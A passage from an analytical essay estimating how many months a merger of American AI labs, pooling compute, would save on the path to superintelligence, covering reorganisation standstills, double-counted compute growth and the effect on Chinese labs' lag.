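| 1.65× (m = 2.5, low end) | 9 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2.04× (m = 2.5, median) | 12 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 3.22× (m = 4.5, median) | 17 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The larger merger is more valuable only if it doesn't take much longer to organise. If it needs an eight-month standstill because it includes more companies and more kinds of chips, it saves about 8.5 months, hardly more than the smaller merger saves with a four-month standstill.

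Assuming a complete standstill is pessimistic, because the leading lab could leave its own teams alone at first and add the other labs' chips gradually. If progress continues at half speed for the four months, the smaller merger saves a little over 9 months out of 24, and it saves time as long as at least 6 months of work remain.

A forecast that the leading lab is 24 months from some capability normally assumes that its compute will keep growing. Applying the speedup of 2.04 to such a forecast therefore counts some compute twice, because the lab would have bought it anyway. In the growing-compute model, the smaller merger could save at most 8 months, and a four-month standstill could use up half of that.

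The reversed calculation is easier to justify for the period after AI automates coding, which lasts 16 months with Kokotajlo's settings. A merger with m = 2.5 at the start of that period would bring superintelligence forward by about 8 months without a standstill and by 4 months with one. The same merger halfway through the period, with only 8 months of work left, would save almost nothing.

A merger would also save more time before AI is very capable than in the dangerous period afterward, if adding compute has the reverse effect of cutting it. AI Futures Project considers rules that would leave labs with about a tenth of their compute for improving capabilities, and finds that most of the resulting delay comes at relatively low capability levels.

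An earlier date for an American project could also mean an earlier date for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs' work. They follow it by learning from published research, training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American labs have shown to work. If they could still do this after a merger, they would share some of the project's gain. A national project that published less and released fewer models might prevent much of this, and its lead could then grow even if pooling compute saved it only a few months.
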